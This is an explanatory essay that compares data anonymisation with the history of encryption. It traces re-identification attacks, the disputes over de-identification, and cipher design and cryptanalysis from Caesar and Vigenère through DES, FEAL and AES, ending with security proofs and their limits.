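# Anonymisation and the history of encryption: do public attacks lead to strong standards?

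## What is being compared, and who compares it?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone who holds a secret value can read it. Anonymisation aims to let strangers study published or shared data about people, such as hospital records or census answers, without learning anything about identifiable individuals. For most of its history, encryption relied on improvised methods. Attackers defeated one after another, and the replacements often fared no better. That changed in the last decades of the twentieth century, and today's main encryption standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has withstood public attack since the US government adopted it in 2001. Methods for anonymising data are much younger, and researchers still defeat them regularly. Many people in the field think anonymisation is at an earlier stage of the same development, but they disagree about how encryption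 became strong.

### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message, and the key is the secret value needed to unscramble it. In Julius Caesar's cipher, the sender shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, and that number is the key. Linux Magazine's *Provable security and other problems in modern cryptography* gives an example in which a key of 3 turns "Veni, vidi, vici" into "Yhql, ylgl, ylfl". The recipient, who knows the key, shifts each letter back.

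A break is a demonstration that a scheme fails to give the protection its designers claim. Caesar's cipher is easy to break because a 26-letter alphabet allows only 25 useful shifts. An eavesdropper can try them all in a few minutes and keep the one that produces readable Latin. A modern cipher has so many keys that no computer could try them all, so an attacker has to find a shortcut. Caesar's cipher was also ad hoc: people trusted it because its designers knew of no working attack, and nobody had stated precisely what it guaranteed.

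Anonymisation has no equivalent of the encryption key. Paul Francis (2019), in *Formal versus Empirical Approaches to Data Anonymity*, compares what each technique enables and prevents. Encryption lets a trusted party read a message easily and prevents an untrusted party from reading it. Anonymisation has to let the untrusted party learn as much as possible about the data as a whole, while preventing that same party from learning about the individuals in it. A hospital that encrypts a patient's file for a specialist knows who should read it, but a hospital that publishes ten thousand anonymised files for research does not, and one of the readers may be a patient's former husband.

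The analyses that anonymisation must allow are also much harder to specify than what a cipher must do. Francis notes that the US standards agency NIST needed only eight pages in 1997 to set out its requirements for the cipher that became AES. The manual for PostgreSQL, one program analysts use to query databases, has 3,437 pages, and an ideal anonymisation method would support most of what it describes.

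### De-identification and the ways around it

The usual approach to anonymisation is de-identification, a family of methods that remove names and coarsen or delete other details in individual records. In *De-identification Protocols*, Cavoukian and El Emam (2014) say that de-identification has to deal with two kinds of detail. Direct identifiers, such as a name, telephone number or health insurance number, identify a person on their own. Quasi-identifiers, such as sex, postcode, profession or a significant date, can identify a person in combination. A record for "Anna Schmidt, female, born 14 March 1961, postcode 10115, broken hip" might become "female, born 1961, Berlin, broken hip".

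Many data holders only remove direct identifiers or replace them with codes, and the codes may be weak. In 2014 New York City's taxi regulator answered a freedom-of-information request with a file of the previous year's taxi trips, in which a fixed formula had turned the identifying numbers of cabs and drivers into strings of characters. Because the real numbers were short and followed a known format, anyone could run every possible number through the formula and match the results to the file, much as an eavesdropper can try every shift of Caesar's cipher. One engineer estimated that it would take two hours' work to identify the driver of every trip in the file.

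Quasi-identifiers are a deeper problem, because a data holder who removes all of them has little left to publish. *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) collects the best-known figures. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode) together single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle later repeated the calculation on the 2000 census and got 63.3%. Golle's figure fell to 4.2% when he used only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2% when he used only the year. Making the data less precise therefore helps, at least against an attacker who knows only those three facts.

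Attackers often have side information, which is anything they already know or can look up in other sources. It can be quite ordinary. Someone who sees a woman get into a cab outside her office at 6.10 in the evening can find that trip in the taxi file and see where she got out. Disguising the drivers' numbers better would not have helped her. Damien Desfontaines, a differential privacy practitioner who blogs as Ted, argues that nobody can know for certain which details will turn out to identify someone.

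Estimates of risk therefore depend heavily on guesses about side information. Before a data-mining contest called the Heritage Health Prize, Khaled El Emam and his team de-identified a set of insurance claims and estimated the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. They assumed, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's claims. Using the same data, Narayanan made a different but also plausible assumption, that the attacker knew the year of each visit but not the month or day, and found that up to 12.5% of the patients were vulnerable.

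In a linkage attack, the attacker uses side information to put a name to a record. Sweeney (2015) did this in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, using hospital records sold by Washington State. The records had no names or addresses but included ZIP code, age in years and months, sex, hospital, month of discharge and diagnosis. Sweeney collected newspaper stories that contained the word "hospitalization", used public registers to find the birth date and ZIP code of the people in them, and searched for matching hospital records. Sweeney found the right record in 43% of cases, and the state responded by tightening its rules.

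An attacker can also learn something private about a person without finding their exact record. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, an attacker narrows Alice down to ten records in a medical file. If nine of the ten show liver cancer, the attacker has learned that Alice probably has it. The review *Anonymization* (2024) finds that some aggregate data, such as totals and averages, is also open to attack.

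A cipher is clearly broken if an eavesdropper can read the secret message, but people argue far more about what counts as a break in anonymised data. Sweeney's 43% refers to 35 matches among 81 people in news stories. Cavoukian and El Emam divide the same 35 by the roughly 600,000 records in the whole file and get 0.0058%. The smaller figure treats everyone Sweeney didn't look for as safe, so it measures the damage done by this one experiment rather than the risk to a patient whose accident made the local paper. The dispute over these figures reflects a disagreement about standards. In a column summarised by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, de-identification expert Daniel Barth-Jones says that whether de-identification "works" depends on the test. It fails if people demand an absolute guarantee, but it may pass if they expect a large reduction in risk, as they do from door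 locks and seatbelts.

### Four readings of the comparison

People have drawn quite different conclusions from the history of encryption. Cynthia Dwork (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, describes early cryptography as a cycle of "Propose. Break. Propose again", in which nothing ensured that a new scheme was any better than the old one. On Dwork's account, cryptographers escaped this cycle by defining exactly what it would mean to break a scheme and how much information and computing power the attacker had, and then proving that no such attacker could succeed. A scheme with such a proof can still be broken if the definition is too weak. For example, a system that is safe against someone who only listens may fail against someone who can submit scrambled messages and find out whether each is well formed, as Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 with an attack on a widely used format. Cryptographers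 can then adopt a strictly more demanding definition, so a break leads to progress. Dwork and Pottenger, in *Toward Practicing Privacy* (2013), hold that data analysis also needs a rigorous definition of privacy. Dwork's candidate is differential privacy, which she helped to invent and which limits mathematically how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, credits definitions with changing the character of cryptography and suspects that they could do the same for other fields.

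Francis draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He discloses that he is the primary inventor of Diffix and a co-founder of Aircloak, the company that markets it. Diffix is an anonymisation system that sits between an analyst and a database and alters or refuses queries that could serve a known attack. Francis notes that AES has no proof of the kind Dwork describes. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), which two parties use to agree on a key, does rest on a mathematical problem that nobody has solved efficiently. But ECC is slow, so people encrypt the message itself with AES and accept the risk of an unknown attack. Francis therefore writes that "Diffix is to AES what differential privacy is to ECC". In his view, an unproven method can be legitimate if its design is public and outsiders have good reason to attack it. He admits that the comparison is limited, because AES is far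 simpler than Diffix and hundreds of researchers have studied it over decades, whereas Diffix was less than three years old when he wrote and only a handful of people had studied it. A reviewer had complained that such work reopens an arms race that differential privacy ended. Francis answers that the race never stopped, since few organisations use differential privacy, and calls it "both inevitable and manageable".

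Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, defend the older methods. In ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), they blame commentators for overstating what the attacks had shown, and a press release carried by CNW (2014) calls the resulting view a myth. In 1997 Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by matching his birth date, sex and ZIP code against a list of voters. US health privacy rules later required data holders to coarsen or remove such details. Cavoukian and Castro conclude that people should cite the attack as "evidence for the improvement of de-identification techniques and methods", and say that using it against today's standards is highly misleading. Cavoukian and El Emam cite a 2011 review that found 14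 published re-identification attacks, only two of them on properly de-identified data. One of those two identified just 0.013% of the records. Cavoukian and Castro accept, however, that data with very many details per person may need legal restrictions as well, and Cavoukian and El Emam concede that no effective method exists for genetic data.

Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten soon replied to that defence that they found no evidence that de-identification works in theory or in practice, according to *No silver bullet*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. El Emam and Arbuckle defended the method in *De-Identification*. The following year Narayanan and Felten, now with Joanna Huey, set out a fuller argument. Security engineers have long criticised "penetrate and patch", the habit of waiting for a break and then repairing the hole, and Narayanan and colleagues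 think it is even worse for data than for software. Computer owners install patches to protect their own machines. A researcher who has already downloaded a set of hospital records gains nothing by replacing it with a safer version that is no more useful, and the data holder cannot take the first version back. "When no one applies patches," they write, "penetrate-and-patch becomes simply penetrate." Side information also keeps growing, so a file that resists attack when it is released may not do so ten years later. Like Dwork, they want methods with provable guarantees, though they also recommend releasing data to narrower audiences in the meantime.

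Dwork and Francis disagree mainly about why modern ciphers are secure. If the reason is proof, attacks on unproven anonymisation methods will keep leading to more unproven methods. If open attack on a public design is enough, a system like Diffix might eventually be trusted as much as those ciphers. Cavoukian and Castro disagree with Narayanan and colleagues about how useful it is to break an anonymisation method after the data have been released, since a better rule protects people in the next release but not those in the last one. Whether public attacks can lead to anonymisation standards as strong as those for encryption depends on why repeated attack and redesign worked for ciphers, and on how much of that applies to data about people.

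## How did encryption get from broken ciphers to the Advanced Encryption Standard?

For several centuries the advantage alternated between the people who designed ciphers and the people who attacked them, sometimes staying with one side for generations. Caesar's cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, is weak because it has so few keys. A cipher that swaps each letter for an arbitrary substitute has about 4 × 10^26 keys but is still easy to break, because it always turns E into the same symbol. E is the most common letter in English, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for E. The Vigenère cipher, invented in the sixteenth century, disrupts this kind of letter counting by using several Caesar shifts in rotation. According to the textbook chapter *The Vigenère Cipher and Kasiski Examination*, people considered it unbreakable for nearly three centuries.

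### A repeated fragment gives away the key

The key to a Vigenère cipher is a word. Suppose it is FOX. F comes 5 places after A in the alphabet, O comes 14 places after it and X 23, so the sender shifts the first letter of the message by 5, the second by 14, the third by 23, the fourth by 5 again, and so on. "Send the gold to the port under the fort" becomes:

XSKIHEJULQRQTHEJDLWHRSRBWHEJTLWH

The letter E now appears as S, J or B, depending on where it falls, and counting letters in the whole message reveals little.

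Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, published a way round this in 1863. Charles Babbage had used the same method in England years earlier without publishing it. The attacker looks for fragments that occur more than once. A repeat usually means that the same piece of the original message was encrypted with the same part of the key, which happens only if the gap between the repeats is a multiple of the key's length. HEJ begins at the 5th, 14th and 26th letters, so the gaps are 9 and 12. LWH begins at the 18th and 30th, a gap of 12. The only numbers that divide both 9 and 12 are 1 and 3. A one-letter key would give Caesar's cipher, so the key has three letters.

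The attacker then writes the message out in three columns. One letter of the key governs each column, so each column is an ordinary Caesar cipher. In a long message, the most common letter in each column reveals its shift. In this short one, it is quicker to notice that HEJ occurs three times in 32 letters and so probably stands for THE. Turning T into H takes a shift of 14, H into E a shift of 23, and E into J a shift of 5, which gives the key letters O, X and F. The fragment starts at the fifth letter of the message, where the second letter of the key applies, so the key is FOX.

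Short fragments can repeat by chance, so an attacker would collect many gaps between repeats and look for a number that divides most of them. *Nineteenth Century Revelations* reproduces Kasiski's observations in English. He noted that repeats are more frequent in a simple one-alphabet cipher but rarely fall at regular intervals.

### Secret ciphers and secret breaks

Twenty years after Kasiski's book, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs could name no other published work on ciphers of this type. His article *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six principles for ciphers that armies could use by telegraph. The one that cryptographers still cite is that the method must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy captures it, so only the key needs to be secret. An army that loses a cipher machine or a manual can issue new keys in a day, but it cannot invent, manufacture and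 distribute a new system each time.

Kerckhoffs asked designers to assume that the enemy already had their methods, but he did not ask them to publish those methods, and for almost another century hardly anyone did. Diffie and Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, remark that cryptography was so valuable to soldiers and diplomats that they usually practised it in secrecy. The same people did most of the codebreaking, and they had good reason to keep quiet about it. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, read much of Germany's Enigma-encrypted traffic, and Britain kept this secret until the 1970s. When nobody announces a break, it does not help to improve the next design, and users go on trusting the broken cipher.

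### The knapsack system

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed a new kind of cipher with two keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published one of the first working schemes in 1978. It relied on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. No efficient method is known for solving this problem in general when the list is long.

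The private key is a list of numbers in which each is larger than all the earlier ones combined, which makes the problem easy. Take 2, 3, 6, 13. To disguise the list, the owner multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 31, which gives the public list 3, 20, 9, 4. To send the bits 1011 (a bit is a 0 or a 1), someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits the sum, 16. The owner multiplies 16 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after division by 31, which is 21. Working down the private list from the largest number, 13 fits into 21 and leaves 8, 6 fits and leaves 2, 3 does not fit, and 2 does, so the message is 1011. An eavesdropper has only the public list, which lacks this ordering, and with a hundred numbers there are 2^100 combinations to try.

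Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme in 1982 without solving the knapsack problem in general. The owner's method for unscrambling a message depends on the fraction 11/31. Multiplying this fraction by the public numbers 3 and 20 gives 1 + 2/31 and 7 + 3/31. Both results are just above a whole number because the secret numbers 2 and 3 are small compared with 31. In a real key, the first few secret numbers are much smaller relative to the divisor, and very few fractions bring several public numbers so close to whole numbers at once. Shamir found an efficient way to locate a narrow range of such fractions. Any fraction in that range works, even if the owner never used it, because it turns the public list back into an easy one.

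Merkle and Hellman had also proposed disguising the list several times over. Merkle had offered $100 for a break of the basic scheme, which Shamir won, and then offered $1,000 for a break of the repeated version. Ernest Brickell won that in 1984. The knapsack problem itself remained as hard as before. The trouble was that the lists people could use as keys were not typical lists, and the disguise left traces. (Semantic security, a precise statement of what an encrypted message must hide, dates from the same year as Shamir's attack.)

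### The Data Encryption Standard and its short key

By then, the US government had already chosen a cipher for general use. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, asked for proposals in the early 1970s and received one from IBM. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, NBS published the cipher's details in March 1975, asked for comments, held two public workshops in 1976 and issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. For the first time, outsiders could study a cipher that a government recommended and that banks would depend on.

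DES scrambles text in blocks of 64 bits, repeating the same operation for 16 rounds. In each round, it mixes one half of the block with part of the key, passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to alter the other half. The S-boxes matter most, because without them an attacker could recover the key by solving simple equations.

Outsiders were suspicious because IBM did not explain how its designers had chosen the S-boxes, and because the key was only 56 bits long, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the US government, had advised on the design. A Senate inquiry concluded in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. Some cryptographers feared that the agency had planted a weakness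 only it could use.

Diffie and Hellman argued that the 56-bit key was too short. An attacker who has one block of text and its encrypted form can try all 2^56 keys. Diffie and Hellman proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that would try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford in 1977 but a criminal could not.

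NBS took the idea seriously enough to ask a workshop to design such a machine (NBS, 1976). The participants were sceptical. NBS (1977) repeats their estimates that it would cost at least $72 million, be finished by 1990 and have a low probability of success. One participant put the cost at $200 million and thought nobody would ever build it. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years, but the general response was that the key was still long enough for economic data such as money transfers.

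### FEAL and the new methods of attack

DES was slow in software, so other designers tried to make faster ciphers. In 1987 Akihiro Shimizu and Shoji Miyaguchi of the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, the Fast Data Encipherment Algorithm, which had four rounds to DES's sixteen. The next year Bert den Boer published a break that used at most 10,000 chosen plaintexts, which are messages the attacker selects and gets the key's holder to encrypt. Sean Murphy cut the number to 20 in 1990. NTT moved to eight rounds, and researchers broke that version too. NTT then let users choose the number of rounds, but in 1991 Eli Biham and Shamir showed that their attack was faster than trying every key for any version with up to 31 rounds.

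This is a very pure example of Dwork's cycle of proposing and breaking. FEAL failed to protect data, but it was public, and researchers could break its weaker versions on ordinary computers, so they could find out within hours whether an idea worked. Much of what cryptographers now know about attacking ciphers of this type dates from these years, and two of the methods were later tested on DES.

Biham and Shamir's method, differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits. When the cipher mixes the same key bits into both messages, the difference between them stays the same, so an attacker can follow it through the cipher without knowing the key. The S-boxes do change the difference, but some results are more likely than others. The attacker finds a likely path through all but the last round or so and collects the encryptions of many pairs. They then try each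 possible value of the key bits in the final round, work backwards through that round, and identify the correct value by how often the predicted difference turns up.

Mitsuru Matsui's method, linear cryptanalysis, grew out of an attack on FEAL that he published with Atsuhiro Yamagishi in 1992. It looks for a set of message bits, scrambled bits and key bits whose sum is an even number slightly more or less than half the time. With enough text, the attacker can detect the imbalance and work out the key bits. The attacker needs to know the messages but does not have to choose them.

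An attack using about 2,000 chosen plaintexts broke eight-round FEAL. DES was far more resistant. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) report in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that the differential attack on DES requires 2^47 chosen plaintexts and the linear attack 2^43 known plaintexts. At eight bytes a block, that is about 1.1 × 10^15 and 7 × 10^13 bytes respectively, all encrypted under a single key. They add that NIST knew of no case in which anyone had carried out these attacks on DES. That can only apply to DES in actual use, because in 1994 Matsui ran the linear attack on text generated for the purpose. It took 12 workstations 50 days, and most of that time was spent producing the text.

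DES was much stronger than FEAL against differential cryptanalysis because the IBM team already knew about the method, which appeared in print more than a decade after DES was designed. Don Coppersmith, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), described safeguards against it that the designers had built in from the beginning. According to the journalist Steven Levy, cited in the Wikipedia entry *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM researchers discovered the method in 1974 and the NSA asked them to keep it secret. Coppersmith wrote that it was kept secret because it could be used against many other ciphers, and publishing it could have harmed national security.

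The suspicion about the S-boxes was wrong, since they were much more resistant to differential cryptanalysis than randomly chosen ones would have been, but the suspicion about the key was justified. The secrecy also harmed other cipher designers. The designers of FEAL published their cipher thirteen years after IBM's discovery, apparently unaware of an attack that a few people at IBM and the NSA already understood.

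The same dilemma came back in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026). The two companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

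### Searching every key

The attack that Diffie and Hellman had described eventually broke DES. By 1993 cryptographers had a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, though nobody had announced building one. In 1997 and early 1998 volunteers pooling their computers over the internet won two public contests to find a DES key. Then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, built a dedicated machine. EFF announced in July 1998 that the project had taken less than a year and cost under $250,000. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and, after 56 hours, found the key in a new contest, which decrypted the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys."

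According to its builders' account, which Rambus hosts, EFF's machine had over 37,000 active search units, and most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less. Even at the full price, about eleven machines could have tried every key in the 20 hours that Diffie and Hellman had proposed, for less than $3 million. In January 1999, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

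At 88 billion keys a second, the time to try every key is easy to work out:

- 56-bit key: 2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys. Dividing by 8.8 × 10^10 keys a second gives about 820,000 seconds, or 9.5 days.
- 128-bit key: 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Dividing by the same speed gives about 3.9 × 10^27 seconds, or 1.2 × 10^20 years.

On average an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys, which for DES would take EFF's machine just under five days. EFF was a little lucky to find its key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take almost nine billion times the age of the universe. Even a billion machines, each a billion times as fast as EFF's, would need about 120 years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, and a 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a DES key.

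Diffie (1998) predicted in a foreword to EFF's book about the machine that people who had invested in DES equipment would convince themselves DES was adequate and keep using it for decades. NIST did not withdraw DES until 2005, and it allowed Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys, until the end of 2023.

### The contest for a successor

NIST had started to look for a replacement before EFF's machine ran. It announced the effort in January 1997, held a public workshop on the selection criteria in April and issued a formal call in September. The new cipher had to have a public design, handle blocks of 128 bits and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and be available worldwide without royalties. Unexplained design choices had raised doubts about the Data Encryption Standard for years, so entrants took care to explain theirs. For example, Serpent's designers derived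 its S-boxes from those of DES by a fixed procedure, to show that they had hidden nothing in them.

Fifteen candidates from twelve countries went forward in August 1998, and NIST asked the research community to help analyse them (NIST, 1999). Cryptographers at the first conference found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, before the conference ended. Nearly 200 people attended the second conference, held in Rome in March 1999 (Dworkin, 1999). That August NIST chose five finalists and asked for more attacks. By the third conference in April 2000 it had received 37 papers, and it put all of them on its website, along with 136 sets of public comments. The NSA also took part, but this time some of its work was public, including a report on the finalists' hardware performance that was released in May 2000 and is listed among NIST's contest documents.

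The contest also gave each team a reason to attack its rivals' ciphers, and the teams included some of the best codebreakers outside government. Members of the Twofish team, for example, found the attacks on eight and nine rounds of Rijndael, the cipher that eventually won.

Nobody broke any of the five finalists, but attackers did break weakened versions with fewer rounds. The gap in rounds between those versions and the full cipher gave NIST a rough idea of each candidate's security margin, meaning how far the best known attack was from a practical one. The figures below come from Nechvatal and colleagues.

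| Finalist | Submitted by | Rounds in the full cipher | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 32, of which 16 form the core | 11 core rounds, with the outer layers removed | High |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 10, 12 or 14, depending on the key | 7, 7 or 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | 9 | High |
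| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues | 16 | 6 | High |

The counts are not directly comparable, because one round of Rijndael or Serpent changes the whole block, while the other three ciphers need two. Simple ciphers also attract more attackers, which makes them look worse in a short contest. NIST's team conceded that estimating the finalists' security was "largely guesswork, as in the case of any unbroken cryptosystem".

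NIST proposed Rijndael as the AES in October 2000, although three of its rivals had higher security margins. It judged Rijndael secure enough, and the cipher ran fast on almost everything, from smart cards to large computers. Several commenters wanted NIST to add rounds, but it declined because there was no agreement on how many, and any change would have required redoing much of the performance testing. People also argued over whether to choose more than one cipher in case somebody broke the winner. Most people at the third conference preferred a single standard, and NIST agreed, partly because Triple DES and other approved ciphers would still be available. AES became official in late 2001. NIST has since used similar open contests to choose methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

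### The best attacks on AES today

A quarter of a century later, the best published attack on the full cipher recovers a 128-bit key with about 2^126.1 operations, nearly four times fewer than trying every key (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011, *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*). At the speed of EFF's machine, that would still take more than 3 × 10^19 years. There are better shortcuts for the versions with longer keys, but they assume that the attacker can see messages encrypted under several keys and has chosen how those keys are related. Sensible systems prevent this by generating keys at random.

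Most researchers therefore still study reduced versions. For 128-bit keys, the best attacks reach seven of the ten rounds, as they did in 2000, but they have become more efficient. Those known in 2000 required nearly all 2^128 possible blocks. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean reduced the data to 2^105 chosen plaintexts, with 2^99 units of work. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (2026), reduced the work to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts it.

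Their attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker first builds a huge table of the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce, then guesses just enough of the key to undo the outer rounds and checks whether the remaining pattern is in the table. A wrong guess almost never gives a match. Nasr and Carlini found a way to summarise each pattern so that the result does not depend on one particular byte of the key. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256.

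The trick works because the AES S-box follows a simple algebraic formula. Daemen and Rijmen chose the formula because it gives provably strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis. Nechvatal and colleagues recorded critics' concern during the contest that this mathematical structure might one day help an attacker. The critics were right that it could, but so far it has made a seven-round attack a few hundred times faster without extending the attack to an eighth round.

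An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack with almost no human help. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this cost about $100,000, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the result was correct. The attack is too large to run, because the chosen plaintexts alone would fill about 6 × 10^32 bytes, so Nasr and Carlini tested the whole attack on a miniature version of AES and timed its main components on the real one. Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, calls it a modest improvement on the 2013 work and doubts whether the gain would survive in practice once all the details were worked out. A separate team, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), had a similar idea at almost the same time. Their paper, *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, also exploits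 the S-box's formula to speed up the 2013 attack, and likewise reports no threat to the full cipher.

The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack, or any attack on the full ten rounds, may matter more than what it found. He points out that researchers had already put thousands of hours into ciphers of this kind, and that most of that work went unpublished because it did not succeed.

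## What made encryption standards hold: proof, public attack or spare strength?

AES has held because attacks have not reached its last rounds, but nobody has proved that they never will. Other parts of modern encryption have security proofs, and Dwork credits proofs with ending the cycle of proposing and breaking schemes. Some schemes with proofs have been broken and others have lasted without them, although the two histories are often told as one.

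### Semantic security as a game

Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s, but it needs a key as long as the message. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed semantic security, a requirement that practical ciphers could meet. An attacker who sees an encrypted message must learn nothing from it, apart from its length, that they could not have worked out without it. A spy who thinks a general is equally likely to order an attack or a retreat should still think so after seeing the encrypted order.

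Cryptographers usually check this requirement with an equivalent game between an attacker and a challenger:

1. The challenger makes a public key and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, such as "attack" and "defend".
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

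In the test for semantic security, an attacker is given the encryption of one of two known messages and must say which it is. Guessing is right half the time, and a scheme is semantically secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better.

The game rules out any public-key scheme that always encrypts a message the same way. The attacker encrypts both messages with the public key, sees which result matches the ciphertext they were given, and wins every time. The Merkle-Hellman knapsack system always turned 1011 into 16, so it would have failed this test even if Shamir had never found his attack. Public-key encryption therefore has to include randomness, so that each message has a huge number of possible encrypted forms.

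Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. Suppose the owner picks two secret prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, along with a specially chosen number, 6. To send a 0, someone squares a random number and sends the remainder after division by 77. To send a 1, they multiply the square by 6 before taking the remainder. A 0 might be sent as 4, 9 or 23, and a 1 as 24, 54 or 73. To decrypt, the owner divides the received number by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means 1. An eavesdropper who does not know the two primes cannot use this test. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody has published an efficient way to find them, or to tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 without them.

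### Proof by reduction

Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme is semantically secure if that last problem is hard. They used a reduction, which means they showed that anyone who could win the game could also solve the problem.

A mathematician could use a program that wins the game 60% of the time to work out whether a number is the kind that stands for 0 or the kind that stands for 1. Multiplying the number by a random square gives a fresh encryption of the same bit. The mathematician makes thousands of these, feeds them to the program and counts how often it answers "1", then does the same with 0s and 1s they encrypted themselves. A program that wins 60% of games must answer "1" about 20 percentage points more often for encrypted 1s than for encrypted 0s, so the counts show which kind the number is. If this problem is too hard for anyone to solve, no such program can exist.

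In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, an attacker who can read some of the messages sent under a key can use the same method to read all of them, so there are no easy special cases to look for. The knapsack system had no such property, and its keys turned out to be easy cases of a hard problem.

### What a proof leaves out

A reduction proves an encryption scheme secure only on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any of the problems behind public-key encryption is hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, argues that these assumptions are shaky and that AI-powered mathematics might overturn them.

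The definition can also be too weak, as Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack showed. RSA, the best-known public-key system, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. In the 1990s many web servers used it with a standard message format and replied with an error if a decrypted message did not have that format. RSA also lets an attacker alter an encrypted message so that its hidden content is multiplied by a known amount. Bleichenbacher's attack sends altered messages to the server and uses each reply to narrow the range of possible contents. About a million of these messages were enough to recover the key to a web session.

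The game above does not cover this, because its attacker never gets anything decrypted. In a stronger version, the attacker may also ask the challenger to decrypt any encrypted message except the one under test. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is not secure in this version. Suppose the message under test is 24. The attacker multiplies it by 4, a square, and divides by 77, leaving a remainder of 19. This is a different encryption of the same bit, so the challenger has to decrypt it, and the attacker learns the answer. The attack uses the same property that makes the proof work.

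Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published the stronger definition in 1991, seven years before Bleichenbacher's attack, but many practitioners thought the threat it addressed was unrealistic. After the attack, the definition became the normal requirement for public-key encryption. Later in 1998, the RSA standard gained a new format, OAEP, with a proof that it met the stronger definition. Many servers kept the old format and tried to hide the error messages. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that 27 of the 100 most popular websites were still vulnerable to variants of the 1998 attack.

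In 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in OAEP's proof, which other cryptographers repaired for RSA that year. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), and Alfred Menezes used this case in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007). They objected to the name "provable security" because the proofs are reductions, and argued that they give practitioners more confidence than is warranted.

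Koblitz and Menezes also worried about loose reductions. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who breaks a scheme in some number of steps could solve the hard problem in 2^60 times as many. If the best known way of solving the problem takes 2^112 steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^52 steps. EFF's 1998 machine tested 2^52 keys in about 14 hours. The scheme may be much stronger than that, but the proof does not show it. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that people often chose key sizes without allowing for this loss.

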